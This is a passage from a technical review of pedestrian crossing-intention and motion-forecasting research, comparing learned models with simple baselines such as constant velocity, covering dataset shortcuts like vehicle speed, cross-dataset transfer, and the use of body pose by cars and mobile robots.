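| PedCMT (2024) | boxes, speed | 93%, 0.87 | 88%, 0.65 | 71%, 0.80 |
| TrajFusionNet (2025) | images, boxes, speed | 92%, 0.86 | 89%, 0.72 | 74%, 0.82 |
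| ESIA (2026) | images, boxes, speed | 92%, 0.87 | 88%, 0.72 | 73%, 0.79 |

*SafeCrossNet* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% on PIE and 90% on JAAD. The PIE result is 20 points above its baseline, but the JAAD result is only seven points above its baseline if it refers to JAAD-all. On JAAD-beh, where most people cross, PCPA does worse than always answering "will cross", and the best model in the table beats that constant answer by 11 points.

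The recent models are also hard to rank because papers report different results for the same model. For PCPA on JAAD-all, Landry and Akhloufi list an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 0.57, while Wu and colleagues list 85% and 0.68. That difference is larger than the one between TrajFusionNet and ESIA.

Landry and Akhloufi show errors from ordinary situations. In one, the car stops at a zebra crossing to let others pass, and a person standing still nearby suddenly crosses outside the markings. In another, the car is turning, so someone walking along the roadside moves across the picture as a crossing pedestrian would. ESIA's failures include cases where dense traffic hides a pedestrian, the light is poor, or people are too far away to see clearly. Wu and colleagues suggest adding finer cues such as gaze and gait.

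### What pose adds

The highest PIE accuracy in the table belongs to PedCMT, which uses no image of the pedestrian. This suggests that posture contributes little to these scores. In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested five trained models, including PCPA, by shuffling one input at a time among pedestrians in similar settings, so that a model might receive one person's pose with another person's box. Shuffling lowered accuracy by an average of 9.1 points for the boxes, 5.1 for the car's speed, 4.7 for the image crops and 1.3 for the poses.

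Posture may still be informative despite this result. Pose estimates are poor for people who are distant or partly hidden, so the models may have learned to ignore them. The image crop also shows the body, so a model given the wrong joints can still use the picture, much as Schmidt and Färber's observers managed without seeing the head. Pose mattered somewhat more when the car was standing still and its speed couldn't distinguish one pedestrian from another.

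Pose also takes time to compute. Landry and Akhloufi measured 48 milliseconds per prediction for PCPA, including 33 for OpenPose, compared with 12 milliseconds for all of TrajFusionNet.

Rasouli and Kotseruba argue that appearance matters more for predicting intention than for predicting action. In their tests, SFGRU, which uses images and pose, predicted PIE's intention labels with 76% accuracy, compared with 70% for PedFormer, which relies mainly on motion. For crossing actions, SFGRU scored 83% and PedFormer 89%. Their conclusion is plausible, but these scores support it only weakly. About 75% of the intention samples are labeled "wants to cross", so always giving that answer would be almost as accurate as SFGRU, and PedFormer had the higher balanced accuracy on intention (0.45 versus 0.41).

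Counts of what pedestrians do provide better evidence that the body gives early information. Vinkestijn and You found that four seconds before the event, 73% of the people in PIE who went on to cross had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who did not cross. A turned head doubles the odds of crossing. With the 27% base rate in their four-second test, it raises the probability to 42%. Moving towards the road was a much weaker sign that early, at 38% versus 30%, and became useful only in the last two seconds. Standing still roughly halved the odds of crossing.

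### The car's speed as a shortcut

Azarmi and colleagues also trained a model only on the recording car's speed, with no information about the pedestrian. On PIE, it had an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74, close to the 0.86 and 0.77 they list for PCPA with all four inputs.

Rasouli and Kotseruba's counts show why this works. The table divides their PIE test samples by the car's speed, and the last column gives PedFormer's average precision.

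| Car's speed | Samples | Share that cross | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1,002 | 79% | 0.95 |
| Up to 5 km/h | 359 | 47% | 0.88 |
| 5–10 km/h | 364 | 28% | 0.85 |
| 10–20 km/h | 835 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 20–30 km/h | 1,206 | 7% | 0.41 |
| Over 30 km/h | 692 | 4% | 0.16 |

On these counts, a rule that predicts crossing when the car is standing still, and not crossing otherwise, is right for 3,785 of 4,458 samples (85%), with an F1 score of 0.70. The four trained models in the same test had accuracies of 83 to 89% and F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.79.

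Some of this connection is real and useful. People do cross in front of cars that have stopped at a red light, and a predictor should take that into account. But a human was driving when these recordings were made. When the driver noticed someone about to step out, he braked, and the camera then recorded a slow car followed by a crossing. A model that learns from this relies partly on the driver's prediction. In a self-driving car, the speed depends on the car's own planner. If the planner hasn't detected a woman at the kerb, the car keeps its speed, the predictor treats that speed as a sign that she will stay where she is, and its output gives the planner no reason to brake.

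The results at higher speeds fit this account. A random ranking would have an average precision about equal to the share of crossers, so part of the decline in the last column is due to crossings becoming rarer. Even so, when the car is moving at more than 30 km/h, a threshold low enough to catch most crossers would also cause many false alarms. A warning matters most for people who cross at these speeds, but they account for only 25 samples, or 0.6% of the test set, so missing all of them would barely lower a model's accuracy.

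Azarmi and colleagues isolated some dangerous cases of this kind. In 17 videos, a pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating. PCPA predicted 7 of these crossings, and the weakest models predicted 2. In another 28 videos, the car had a green light and was turning into the road the pedestrian was crossing. The best model predicted 13 of these. The samples are small, but all five models missed more than half of the crossings in each group.

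Removing the car's speed from the inputs only partly solves the problem. Without speed, TrajFusionNet's accuracy on PIE fell from 92% to 88% and its F1 from 0.86 to 0.79. But the box around a person standing ahead grows as the car approaches and stays the same size when the car stops, so a model can still infer much of the speed from the boxes. Azarmi and colleagues propose replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes, but for someone standing still in the car's path, that rate is the car's speed.

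### Training on one dataset, testing on the other

If a model has learned how pedestrians behave, it should also work on video from another city. Gesnouin and colleagues tested this with 11 models, which they trained on PIE or JAAD and then tested on the other. They left out vehicle speed because JAAD doesn't measure it. Every model got substantially worse, and some did worse than random guesses weighted by the share of pedestrians who crossed. General video-recognition networks did about as well as models designed for pedestrians, so the models' rankings within one dataset did little to predict which would work best on the other.

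They also averaged the predictions of three copies of each model, one trained on PIE, one on JAAD-beh and one on JAAD-all. This is a lenient test, since one of the three copies was always trained on the dataset in question. PCPA's AUC was still only 0.69 on PIE, 0.64 on JAAD-all and 0.57 on JAAD-beh.

The datasets differ in several ways that could cause such losses. Pedestrians appear at different sizes and in different parts of the picture, and the light and the amount of occlusion vary. The share of pedestrians who cross varies even more, and a model carries this base rate over from its training data. Gesnouin and colleagues count 28% crossing in PIE, 19% in JAAD-all and 62% in JAAD-beh.

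Gesnouin and colleagues also checked calibration, which such shifts can upset. In the three-copy test on PIE, two general video networks had similar F1 scores (0.46 and 0.48), but one network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 17 points on average and the other's by 5. A common correction, which rescales a model's confidence to fit held-out data, left an average error of 4 points when the training and test data came from the same dataset. With the averaged copies, the error was twice as large. Pretraining on a large collection of sports videos helped much more. On PIE, it reduced one network's calibration error from 21 points to 3 and raised its AUC from 0.55 to 0.72.

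Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, criticised the habit of training and testing a model on the same dataset. They proposed training it on PIE and JAAD together, then scoring it on each separately. This prevents the model from specialising in one dataset, but it doesn't show how well the model would work with streets or cameras that weren't in its training data, which a car company would need to know before entering a new city.

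### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is trained on far more varied pictures than PIE and JAAD contain, so it might transfer better, and it might recognise a bus stop or a red light without special training. But early attempts were disappointing. Vinkestijn and You cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4V, without training on the task, did worse than specialised models on JAAD, and another in which vision-language models depended heavily on being told the car's speed.

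Their own system, GLANCE-LT, adapts Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The system arranges eight video frames in a grid, marks the pedestrian with a red box and states the car's recent speed in a sentence. The prompt lists seven things for the model to check before answering yes or no, including the head and gaze, whether the person is waiting, the traffic light and what other people are doing. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A second version takes a weighted average of this score and TrEP's score. TrEP is a specialised model that uses only boxes and vehicle speed.

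Vinkestijn and You trained these models on PIE to predict crossing two to four seconds ahead. They also tested the released version of ViCross, an earlier fine-tuned vision-language model. The table gives each model's AUC on PIE and on JAAD, which they did not use to train any of their versions.

| Model | PIE: 2 s, 3 s, 4 s | JAAD: 2 s, 3 s, 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| TrEP (specialised) | 0.88, 0.87, 0.83 | 0.58, 0.44, 0.47 |
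| ViCross (vision-language) | 0.74, 0.73, 0.71 | 0.38, 0.35, 0.48 |
| GLANCE-LT, vision-language part only | 0.86, 0.83, 0.78 | 0.66, 0.57, 0.63 |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | 0.89, 0.89, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.57, 0.56 |

On PIE, the vision-language model alone ranks pedestrians slightly less well than TrEP. The gap is larger on F1, where it scores 0.58 to TrEP's 0.68 when predicting three seconds ahead. Combining the two raises F1 to 0.73, so each has some information that the other lacks. On JAAD, TrEP falls to about chance at three and four seconds, while the vision-language model stays a little above it. Vinkestijn and You take this as evidence that the vision-language model generalises better. The evidence is weak because JAAD provides only 59 clips at four seconds, about 20 of them crossings. With so few cases, an AUC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the true value could well be 0.5.

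The vision-language model also relies on the car's speed. When Vinkestijn and You removed the sentence about speed from the prompt and retrained the model, its F1 at four seconds fell from 0.55 to 0.38. Removing the instruction to check the head and gaze made no difference. With speed as the only cue in the prompt, F1 was 0.56, as good as with all seven. Head and gaze alone gave 0.50, well above the 0.31 for a prompt with no cues, so the instruction helped when the prompt had no other cues.

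The images may have been too small for the model to get more from them. Vinkestijn and You shrank every frame to 336 by 336 pixels to fit the model on one graphics processor. At that size, a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels, often too few to show which way the head is turned.

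## Motion forecasting: learned models against simple rules

A crossing predictor gives only the probability that a pedestrian will cross. To steer around people, a planner also needs their future positions, which motion forecasting predicts. Path forecasting treats a pedestrian as a point on the ground. Skeleton forecasting predicts the movement of each joint, which a robot needs when it works within arm's reach of someone. In both tasks, researchers have found that a one-line rule could match or beat the neural networks with the best published scores.

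The standard test for path forecasting uses the ETH and UCY recordings, which show people from above on university campuses and in pedestrian zones. The recordings cover five scenes, called ETH, Hotel, Zara1, Zara2 and Univ. A model receives a person's position every 0.4 seconds for 3.2 seconds, then predicts the next 12 positions, which cover 4.8 seconds. Researchers train the model on four scenes and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each scene has been used for testing. Most models receive only positions, so the scores measure how well they can predict the next few seconds of movement from the path alone.

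Many researchers in skeleton forecasting have used Human3.6M, a set of motion-capture recordings of seven actors doing 15 activities such as walking, smoking and talking on the phone. In a typical test, a model takes two seconds of movement as input and predicts the joint angles up to 0.4 seconds ahead.

### From social forces to Social LSTM

In 1995, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described walkers as if forces pushed and pulled them. Apart from a cap on speed, their model is one equation for how a person's velocity v changes:

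dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ (push from each person) + Σ (push from each wall) + Σ (pull from each attraction) + random variation

Here v₀ is the person's preferred walking speed, e is the direction of their next goal, and τ is the time they take to return to that speed after a disturbance. The forces represent motives, such as wanting to get somewhere or to keep away from strangers, rather than physical forces.

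Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a τ of 0.5 seconds, so a walker who has had to stop accelerates at about 2.7 m/s² when starting again. With their settings, the repulsion from a stranger in front of the walker is only 0.25 m/s² at a distance of one metre, but 1.3 m/s² at half a metre. Simulated crowds using this equation formed lanes of people walking the same way and took turns at a narrow door, although the equation has no terms for lanes or turn-taking.

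Predicting one pedestrian's path is harder than simulating a crowd. The force equation requires the pedestrian's destination, which a camera can't see, and the modeler has to choose the form of each force by hand.

Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, had a neural network learn how people affect each other. An LSTM is a recurrent network that, like the GRUs in PCPA, reads a sequence and keeps a running summary of it. Social LSTM runs one copy for each person in the scene, and each summary h is a list of 128 numbers. At every step, the model lays a grid over the ground around person i and fills each cell (m, n) with the previous summaries of the neighbours standing there:

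Hᵢ(m, n) = Σⱼ 1ₘₙ[xⱼ − xᵢ, yⱼ − yᵢ] hⱼ

The term 1ₘₙ equals 1 if neighbour j is in that cell and 0 otherwise. If a man is ahead of her and a woman is to her left, their summaries go into different cells. If two people are in the same cell, the network adds their summaries. Because a summary reflects how someone has been moving, the network can in principle distinguish a man walking towards her from one walking away.

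The network combines this grid with her own position, updates her summary and outputs a probability distribution for her next position. It then uses its predictions for everyone as observations and repeats the process until it has predicted 4.8 seconds of movement.

Across the five scenes, Social LSTM missed the final position by 0.61 metres on average, compared with 0.98 metres for the same network without the grid. But a version of the social force model that also predicted destinations missed by 0.60 metres. Sharing summaries added little, since the error was 0.64 metres with a grid that recorded only the neighbours' positions.

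Social LSTM's advantage over an ordinary LSTM disappeared in a later attempt to reproduce it. *Social GAN* (2018) reports a final error of 1.54 metres for Social LSTM and 1.52 metres for an LSTM that ignored neighbours. According to the paper, the original team had first trained its model on simulated crowds, and the reproduction omitted this step.

### Assuming that people keep walking

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared such networks with a rule that requires no training. It takes the person's last observed step and repeats it 12 times:

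predicted position after k steps = pₜ + k(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)

They used the standard ETH and UCY protocol and kept any path that allowed at least two predictions. They took scores from the original papers for SR-LSTM, which refines its forecasts by passing messages between pedestrians, and for SoPhie, which also uses images of the scene. They trained or ran the other models themselves, including RED, a recurrent network that considers each person separately.

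| Method | Forecasts per person | ADE / FDE, five-scene average | ADE, Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 / 0.83 m | 0.27 m |
| RED | 1 | 0.44 / 0.91 m | 0.47 m |
| SR-LSTM | 1 | 0.45 / 0.94 m | 0.37 m |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.48 / 0.97 m | 0.39 m |
| Simple feed-forward network | 1 | 0.74 / 1.48 m | 1.59 m |
| Constant acceleration | 1 | 0.84 / 2.11 m | 0.95 m |
| Ordinary LSTM | 1 | 0.99 / 2.08 m | 2.91 m |
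| Constant velocity with random turns | best of 20 | 0.28 / 0.56 m | 0.19 m |
| Social GAN | best of 20 | 0.32 / 0.60 m | 0.38 m |
| SoPhie | best of 20 | 0.54 / 1.15 m | 0.76 m |

Constant velocity had the lowest average error of the methods that make a single forecast. Most of its lead over RED, a neural network, came from the Hotel scene. On the other four scenes, the two were nearly equal, with average errors of 0.42 metres for constant velocity and 0.43 for RED.

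The Hotel scene is difficult for networks because most people in it walk up or down the picture, while in the other scenes most walk across it. A network trained on the other four scenes learns that people tend to move sideways, even though it is given no information about the surroundings. To test this explanation, Schöller and colleagues removed this bias by giving the simple feed-forward network steps instead of absolute positions and rotating the training paths at random. This cut its Hotel error from 1.59 to 0.30 metres. The same changes reduced RED's average error to 0.41 metres, still slightly above the rule's.

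A person's earlier movements also made little difference to the forecast. RED had an average error of 0.41 metres with the full history and 0.40 metres with only the latest step. People walk steadily enough that the earlier steps mostly repeat the information in the last one.

Information about neighbours did not help either. RED's error rose from 0.41 to 0.45 metres when Schöller and colleagues added the past paths of the 12 nearest people, and was 0.44 metres when they added the true future paths of those people. The researchers conclude that interactions either are too complex to predict or have little effect on the average path. These particular networks may instead have been bad at using the information. In one example, the feed-forward network received the future positions of a group standing still and predicted a path straight into them.

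### What a turn costs

Constant-velocity forecasts fail when a person changes direction or speed. Suppose a woman is walking at 1.25 m/s, or half a metre per 0.4-second time step. If she turns by an angle θ just after the last observation and keeps her speed, the error after k time steps is k × sin(θ/2) metres. If she stops instead, the error is 0.5k metres.

| What she does | Error after 0.8 s | ADE over 4.8 s | FDE |
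|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Turns 30° | 0.5 m | 1.7 m | 3.1 m |
| Stops | 1.0 m | 3.3 m | 6.0 m |
| Turns 90° towards the road | 1.4 m | 4.6 m | 8.5 m |

Such errors nearly disappear in an average. If 19 people walk almost straight, with an ADE of 0.2 metres each, and one turns 90° into the road, with an ADE of 4.6 metres, the average for all 20 is 0.42 metres. That is close to the rule's real score on ETH and UCY, even though the forecast for the person who turned is useless.

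The rule recovers quickly after a turn because it uses only the last two positions. Its forecast points in the new direction one step (0.4 seconds) later, in which time a car at 40 km/h covers 4.4 metres. Averaging over more positions would make the forecast less sensitive to measurement errors but would also delay the correction. The rule can't predict when someone standing still at the kerb will start walking. Some path models, such as the one in *Legs Over Arms* (2026), also take the person's pose as an input.

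### Twenty guesses

Making several forecasts lets a model represent different possible paths instead of averaging them. If half the people at some spot turn 30° left and half turn 30° right, the single path with the smallest average squared error goes straight ahead, where nobody walks. Zhang and Berger describe how simpler models tend to learn this kind of implausible "average behavior".

Social GAN generates different possible paths for each person by varying a random input. One network produces the paths, and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. With a single forecast per person, its average displacement error (ADE) was 0.74 metres, slightly worse than an ordinary LSTM's 0.70. When the researchers drew 20 forecasts from the same model and counted only the closest, the error fell to 0.67 metres. It fell to 0.58 metres when they also trained the model with a distance term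 that counted only the closest of 20 forecasts. That term does not penalize errors in the other 19.

Schöller and colleagues showed how much of such an improvement can come from the scoring. They made 20 forecasts with the constant-velocity rule, each time rotating the direction by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25°. The rotations added no information about how people move, but the rule's ADE fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, below the 0.32 metres of an improved version of Social GAN. Social GAN was still better on the three UCY scenes, with an ADE of 0.26 metres on Univ compared with 0.34 for the rule, so it had learned something useful about those scenes.

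The fan of guesses scores so well because one of them is usually close to the right direction. For the woman who turns 30°, the closest of 20 random directions will typically be about three degrees off, which reduces the ADE from 1.7 to about 0.2 metres. But the rule does not predict whether she will turn or which way, and a planner that tried to avoid all 20 lines might find no free route and stop.

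The usual formulas, given in *Socialality Anchors* (2026), are even more lenient. They take the lowest ADE and the lowest FDE separately, so the two published numbers can come from different forecasts.

Best-of-20 scoring remains standard on ETH and UCY, and both *ART* (2026) and *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) use it. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023) instead scores a single path per person, because the accuracy of the most probable forecast matters for driving. A single-path score gives a model no credit for predicting two likely futures, so a planner's designers would also want to check the probability the model assigns to each.

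### Newer path models

Newer networks clearly beat the fan of random turns under the same best-of-20 scoring. *Socialality Anchors* lists errors of 0.18 metres ADE and 0.27 metres FDE for Y-net, a 2021 model, compared with 0.28 and 0.56 for the fan.

Results for single forecasts are mixed. Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026), in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, built a small network that runs on a mobile robot's own computer. *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method that infers walkers' goals from their paths. The table compares the two methods' ADE in metres with that of constant velocity, though test details may differ between papers.

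| Scene | Constant velocity | Al-Tawil and colleagues | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Univ | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

One of the two new models therefore does worse than the rule in every scene, while the other does better in every scene, though its lead may be smaller than it looks. Al-Tawil and colleagues write that they scored single forecasts, but a figure caption refers to the "best prediction" among several samples. They also include Social GAN's best-of-20 errors in a table that is meant to compare single forecasts.

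If learned models capture human behavior better than the constant-velocity rule does, their advantage should be largest where people turn, stop or make way for each other. There is little evidence for this, because most papers report only averages over everyone. *PRISA* (2026), which forecasts road users' paths from lidar at intersections, gives only indirect support. The constant-velocity rule was competitive there because most paths were straight, but it did much worse on turns, which cause most of the conflicts. Learned models therefore have more room to improve on the rule at turns than on straight paths.

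Learned models have trouble with turns too. Al-Tawil and colleagues' network predicted straight walks closely, but when someone turned sharply, it got the initial direction right and then predicted a gentler curve than the person took.

Learned models can also lose their advantage in unfamiliar situations. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests how well models trained on ordinary traffic forecast other vehicles' reactions to an emergency vehicle. Averaged over seven kinds of scene, constant velocity had an ADE of 1.44 metres, compared with 1.88 for the best learned model. A learned model was slightly better in two of the seven, including one in which drivers moved aside to clear a lane. These results concern vehicles, but a pedestrian predictor also has to work on streets that its training data didn't include.

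### Repeating the last pose

In *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks*, Martinez, Black and Romero (2017) found a similarly surprising result for skeleton forecasting when they compared three published networks with a rule that repeats the last observed pose. The table gives each method's errors in joint angles for two activities in Human3.6M. The last row is a network they designed after seeing the result.

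| Forecast | Walking: 80 ms, 400 ms | Discussion: 80 ms, 400 ms |
|---|---|---|
| ERD | 0.93, 1.78 | 2.27, 2.76 |
| LSTM-3LR | 0.77, 1.47 | 1.88, 2.23 |
| SRNN | 0.81, 1.30 | 1.22, 1.93 |
| Repeat the last pose | 0.39, 1.15 | 0.31, 1.04 |
| New network | 0.28, 0.81 | 0.31, 1.09 |

A body can't move far in 80 milliseconds, so the last observed pose is a nearly correct forecast. The older networks made large errors even over this interval because their first predicted pose did not line up with the last observed one, and the skeleton appeared to jump. Their designers had added noise to the training data to keep long forecasts realistic, which made the earliest predictions worse.

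Martinez and colleagues had their network predict the change from one pose to the next, so its forecast starts smoothly when the predicted change is small. They also trained it on its own earlier predictions and on all activities together. With these changes, the network beat the simple rule of repeating the last pose on walking, which is regular, but not on discussion, where people gesture unpredictably. Each result is an average over only eight test sequences, so small differences mean little.

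Giving the network the activity label helped only slightly. Martinez and colleagues suggest that over such short times, physical constraints such as momentum matter more than the person's intentions. That makes these tests a weak measure of how well a model predicts intentions.

Later networks do better over longer times. In *PVRED* (2019), a learned model's error for walking one second ahead was 0.53, compared with 1.26 for repeating the last pose. For jumping, its error was barely lower, at 1.75 compared with 1.77. *KOALA* (2026) estimates poses from WiFi signals and compares its model with the same rule. The model was only slightly better at 100 milliseconds, with a joint error of 52 millimetres compared with the rule's 56, but at one second the errors were 66 and 92 millimetres.

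Researchers have also moved to less artificial settings. In *Multi-Person Human Motion Forecasting in Complex Scenes*, Ozsoy, Doorenbos and Gall (2026) forecast the motion of whole skeletons in kitchens with up to 16 people, using everyone's movements and the positions of furniture and other objects. They tested their model in a kitchen that was not in its training data, on sequences chosen because people were switching activities. Its forecasts of hip position two seconds ahead were off by 27 centimetres on average, compared with 39 for the best of eight earlier learned models. They averaged the errors of four forecasts instead of counting only the best one, so a model could not improve its score just by varying its forecasts at random.

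### Whether better forecasts make better robots

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lower forecast error makes a robot better to share a room with. In each session, two people built towers from coloured blocks at six small tables around a square with 3.5-metre sides. A robot drove between the tables at up to 0.3 m/s, supposedly to monitor their progress, and constantly crossed their paths.

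The analysis covers 80 participants, half in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and half in Toulouse. The American site used a slim 25-kilogram robot called Stretch, and the French site a 227-kilogram PR2. Each pair worked with the robot five times, in a balanced order. The controller stayed the same, but its forecast of the two people changed:

- no forecast, so that the robot ignored them;
- everyone stays where they are;
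- everyone keeps a constant velocity;
- Human Scene Transformer (HST), a neural network trained on the Zara1 scene;
- CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and robot will cooperate to avoid each other.

| Forecast | ADE, Ann Arbor | ADE, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays put | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| HST | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Constant velocity had the lowest forecast error at both sites, but lower error was associated with slightly fewer completed goals per second, both for the people alone and for the people and robot together. Participants walked more smoothly when the error was lower, but their ratings of workload and discomfort had no significant relationship with it. The team was more productive with the robot that ignored people than with HST or CoHAN, although participants found that robot less comfortable than the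 one using HST.

Stratton and colleagues looked for reasons in the recordings and found that forecasts with the same ADE differed widely in how well they captured a person's speed and direction. If the robot underestimates how fast someone is walking, it may try to pass in front of her and block her way. An equally large overestimate could just make it wait.

People also cooperated less than CoHAN assumes. Stratton and colleagues measured how much the robot and people each changed course to prevent an upcoming collision, with negative values meaning that they moved towards one. In Ann Arbor, the robot averaged 0.03 and people −0.04, while in Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and people 0.02. The team suspects that people found the small robot easier to ignore, but the sites also differed in culture and participants' ages.

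These results don't show that accuracy is useless, because the study compared only poor forecasts. Even the best was off by nearly a metre in a room 3.5 metres wide. The team did not adapt HST to a small room. The controller also updated 50 times a second with the simple rules, but only 20 times with HST and 8 with CoHAN, although pilot tests suggested that these slower rates were fast enough.

A smaller comparison favours learned forecasts. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a learned model had a lower error than constant velocity in eight of ten tests. With three pedestrians, it also reduced jerk, the rate at which a robot's acceleration changes, from 0.30 to 0.21 m/s³. Constant velocity was more accurate in one crowded test, where the learned model overreacted.

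Stratton and colleagues likewise found that the robot accelerated more gently with HST than with constant velocity, even though HST's forecasts had a higher ADE. A designer choosing between two predictors would therefore have to test both on the robot.

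## What body pose adds for a mobile robot

A robot in a corridor or canteen sees people at closer range than a car does, but it often has less time to watch them. If a woman steps out of a doorway two metres ahead, the robot hasn't seen her earlier movement, and even a constant-velocity forecast needs two positions. A single image of her body may already show whether she is walking and in which direction. Pose could therefore help a robot more than the crossing tests suggest it helps a car.

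### Pose when someone has just appeared

Salzmann, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with the Human Scene Transformer (HST) in *Robots That Can See*. Stratton and colleagues later used a version of HST trained on the Zara1 scene, which has no pose data, so their navigation experiment does not show what pose adds.

HST starts with a picture of each person, cropped from the robot's cameras. A separate network estimates the 3D positions of 33 body landmarks. Head direction is the line from the midpoint between the ears to the midpoint between the eyes. HST encodes position, landmarks and head direction separately, then uses attention to combine them into one list of numbers for each person at each time step. If the landmarks are missing, HST replaces them with zeros and uses the other inputs. Further attention layers compare every person at every time step with all the others. HST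 then outputs several possible futures for the whole scene, each with a probability.

The researchers trained and tested HST on JRDB, a dataset recorded indoors and outdoors by a mobile robot with lidar and a ring of cameras. They used paths from an automatic tracker, with its errors, rather than hand-corrected paths. The model received up to two seconds of history and predicted the next four seconds.

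When a person had only just appeared, the forecast error was three times as large as with two full seconds of history. Landmarks reduced that error by up to 11%, so they made up for only a small part of the missing history. In one example, a person has just come through a door. The model's most likely forecast without landmarks is that the person stands still, but with landmarks it correctly predicts that the person will walk and in which direction.

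Salzmann and colleagues also compared the cues using only moments when landmarks were available. The ADE of the best forecast was 0.56 metres with positions alone, 0.53 with head direction added and 0.51 with all the landmarks. The researchers suggest that the head shows where someone may go, while the whole body also shows how fast they may move. But even for people within seven metres of the robot, the pose estimator produced landmarks in only about half the time steps.

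### Legs, arms and the whole body

*Legs Over Arms* (2026), from George Mason University, tests which landmarks matter. It rebuilds HST and trains it on JRDB with all 33 skeleton landmarks, ten from the lower body, or ten from the upper body. Some versions add measures calculated from the same landmarks: joint angles and step length for the legs, and arm angles and head direction for the upper body.

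Each model made six forecasts of the next four seconds. The table gives the ADE of the closest forecast and of the one the model ranked most likely. The second figure matters more for planning.

| Input besides position | Closest of six | Most likely forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 m | 0.71 m |
| Whole body | 0.37 m | 0.68 m |
| Whole body, with calculated measures | 0.36 m | 0.62 m |
| Upper body | 0.38 m | 0.83 m |
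| Upper body, with calculated measures | 0.36 m | 0.61 m |
| Legs | 0.34 m | 0.61 m |
| Legs, with calculated measures | 0.34 m | 0.69 m |

Adding leg landmarks reduced the error of the closest forecast by 13%, or five centimetres, and the error of the most likely forecast by ten centimetres. The advantage of leg landmarks over arm landmarks is less certain, because once the calculated measures were added, upper-body landmarks did as well as leg landmarks on the most likely forecast and came within two centimetres of them on the closest.

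Those measures add no information to the landmarks, yet they lowered the upper-body error from 0.83 to 0.61 metres and raised the leg error from 0.61 to 0.69 metres. These changes suggest that the results vary a lot between training runs, and the paper gives only one figure per setup.

Legs are likely to be informative because they move the body. The distance between the feet and the bend of the knees show whether someone is walking and roughly how fast. Arms swing with the steps, but they also carry bags, hold phones and gesture. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

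The whole skeleton includes the legs, so the larger error when using it can't come from missing information. With only about an hour of recordings in JRDB, the model may have learned accidental patterns from the extra landmarks. The ranking of the inputs could also differ for people about to start walking, which an average over all pedestrians would hide. In the motion-capture study that Theisen and colleagues cite, people starting to walk moved their head and shoulders before their legs.

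The researchers also recorded three hours with a different robot, which an operator steered through crowded campus canteens and hallways. Its panoramic camera was 0.85 metres above the ground and captured people's whole bodies even when they were less than a metre away, whereas JRDB's pictures often cut off the legs or heads of people nearby. For these recordings, the researchers had only 2D landmarks, the positions of joints in the image. The error was 1.10 metres without pose, 1.02 with whole-body pose and 1.03 with leg pose alone.

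Pose therefore helped on the second robot too, but the legs had no advantage over the whole body. This may be because the landmarks were 2D instead of 3D. On JRDB, the legs and the whole body also tied when the model received 2D landmarks (0.41 metres each, against 0.42 without pose). Nobody has tested 3D leg landmarks on the second robot. The 3D poses in JRDB came from fitting a model of the human body to the pictures, a method that may be unsuitable for real-time use on a robot, according to the paper.

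### Who will touch the robot

A service robot also has to tell whether a person wants something from it or is just passing. *HUI360* (Lorenzo-Louis, Amadio and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings for this task from a robot called Shelfy, which stood still in nine indoor places, including a cafeteria and a main entrance, and held a tray of food, stickers and pins. Of 4,310 tracks, each following one person, 375 ended in contact with the robot.

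The team also labelled older video of two wheeled trash barrels driving around public squares in New York. Hidden operators steered the barrels by remote control (Bu and Ju, 2024, *SSUP-HRI*). The labelled version, SSUP-A, has 27,698 tracks, of which 419 (1.5%) ended in an interaction.

In both datasets, the label records whether a person physically used the robot, for example by taking a sticker or throwing something away. This avoids having to judge intentions, but someone who wanted a sticker and was too shy to take one counts as a passer-by.

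The upper body contains most of the useful information for predicting contact. Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict contact one second ahead in places that were not in its training data. Using only the area of the person's outline, which indicates distance, the network had an AUC of 0.79. Adding the bounding box raised this to 0.81, and adding 17 body landmarks raised it to 0.91. When they kept only the landmarks for the eyes, ears and shoulders, the AUC was still 0.90. They did not test legs alone, but the head and shoulders show whether someone has turned towards the robot, which matters more for predicting contact than for predicting a path.

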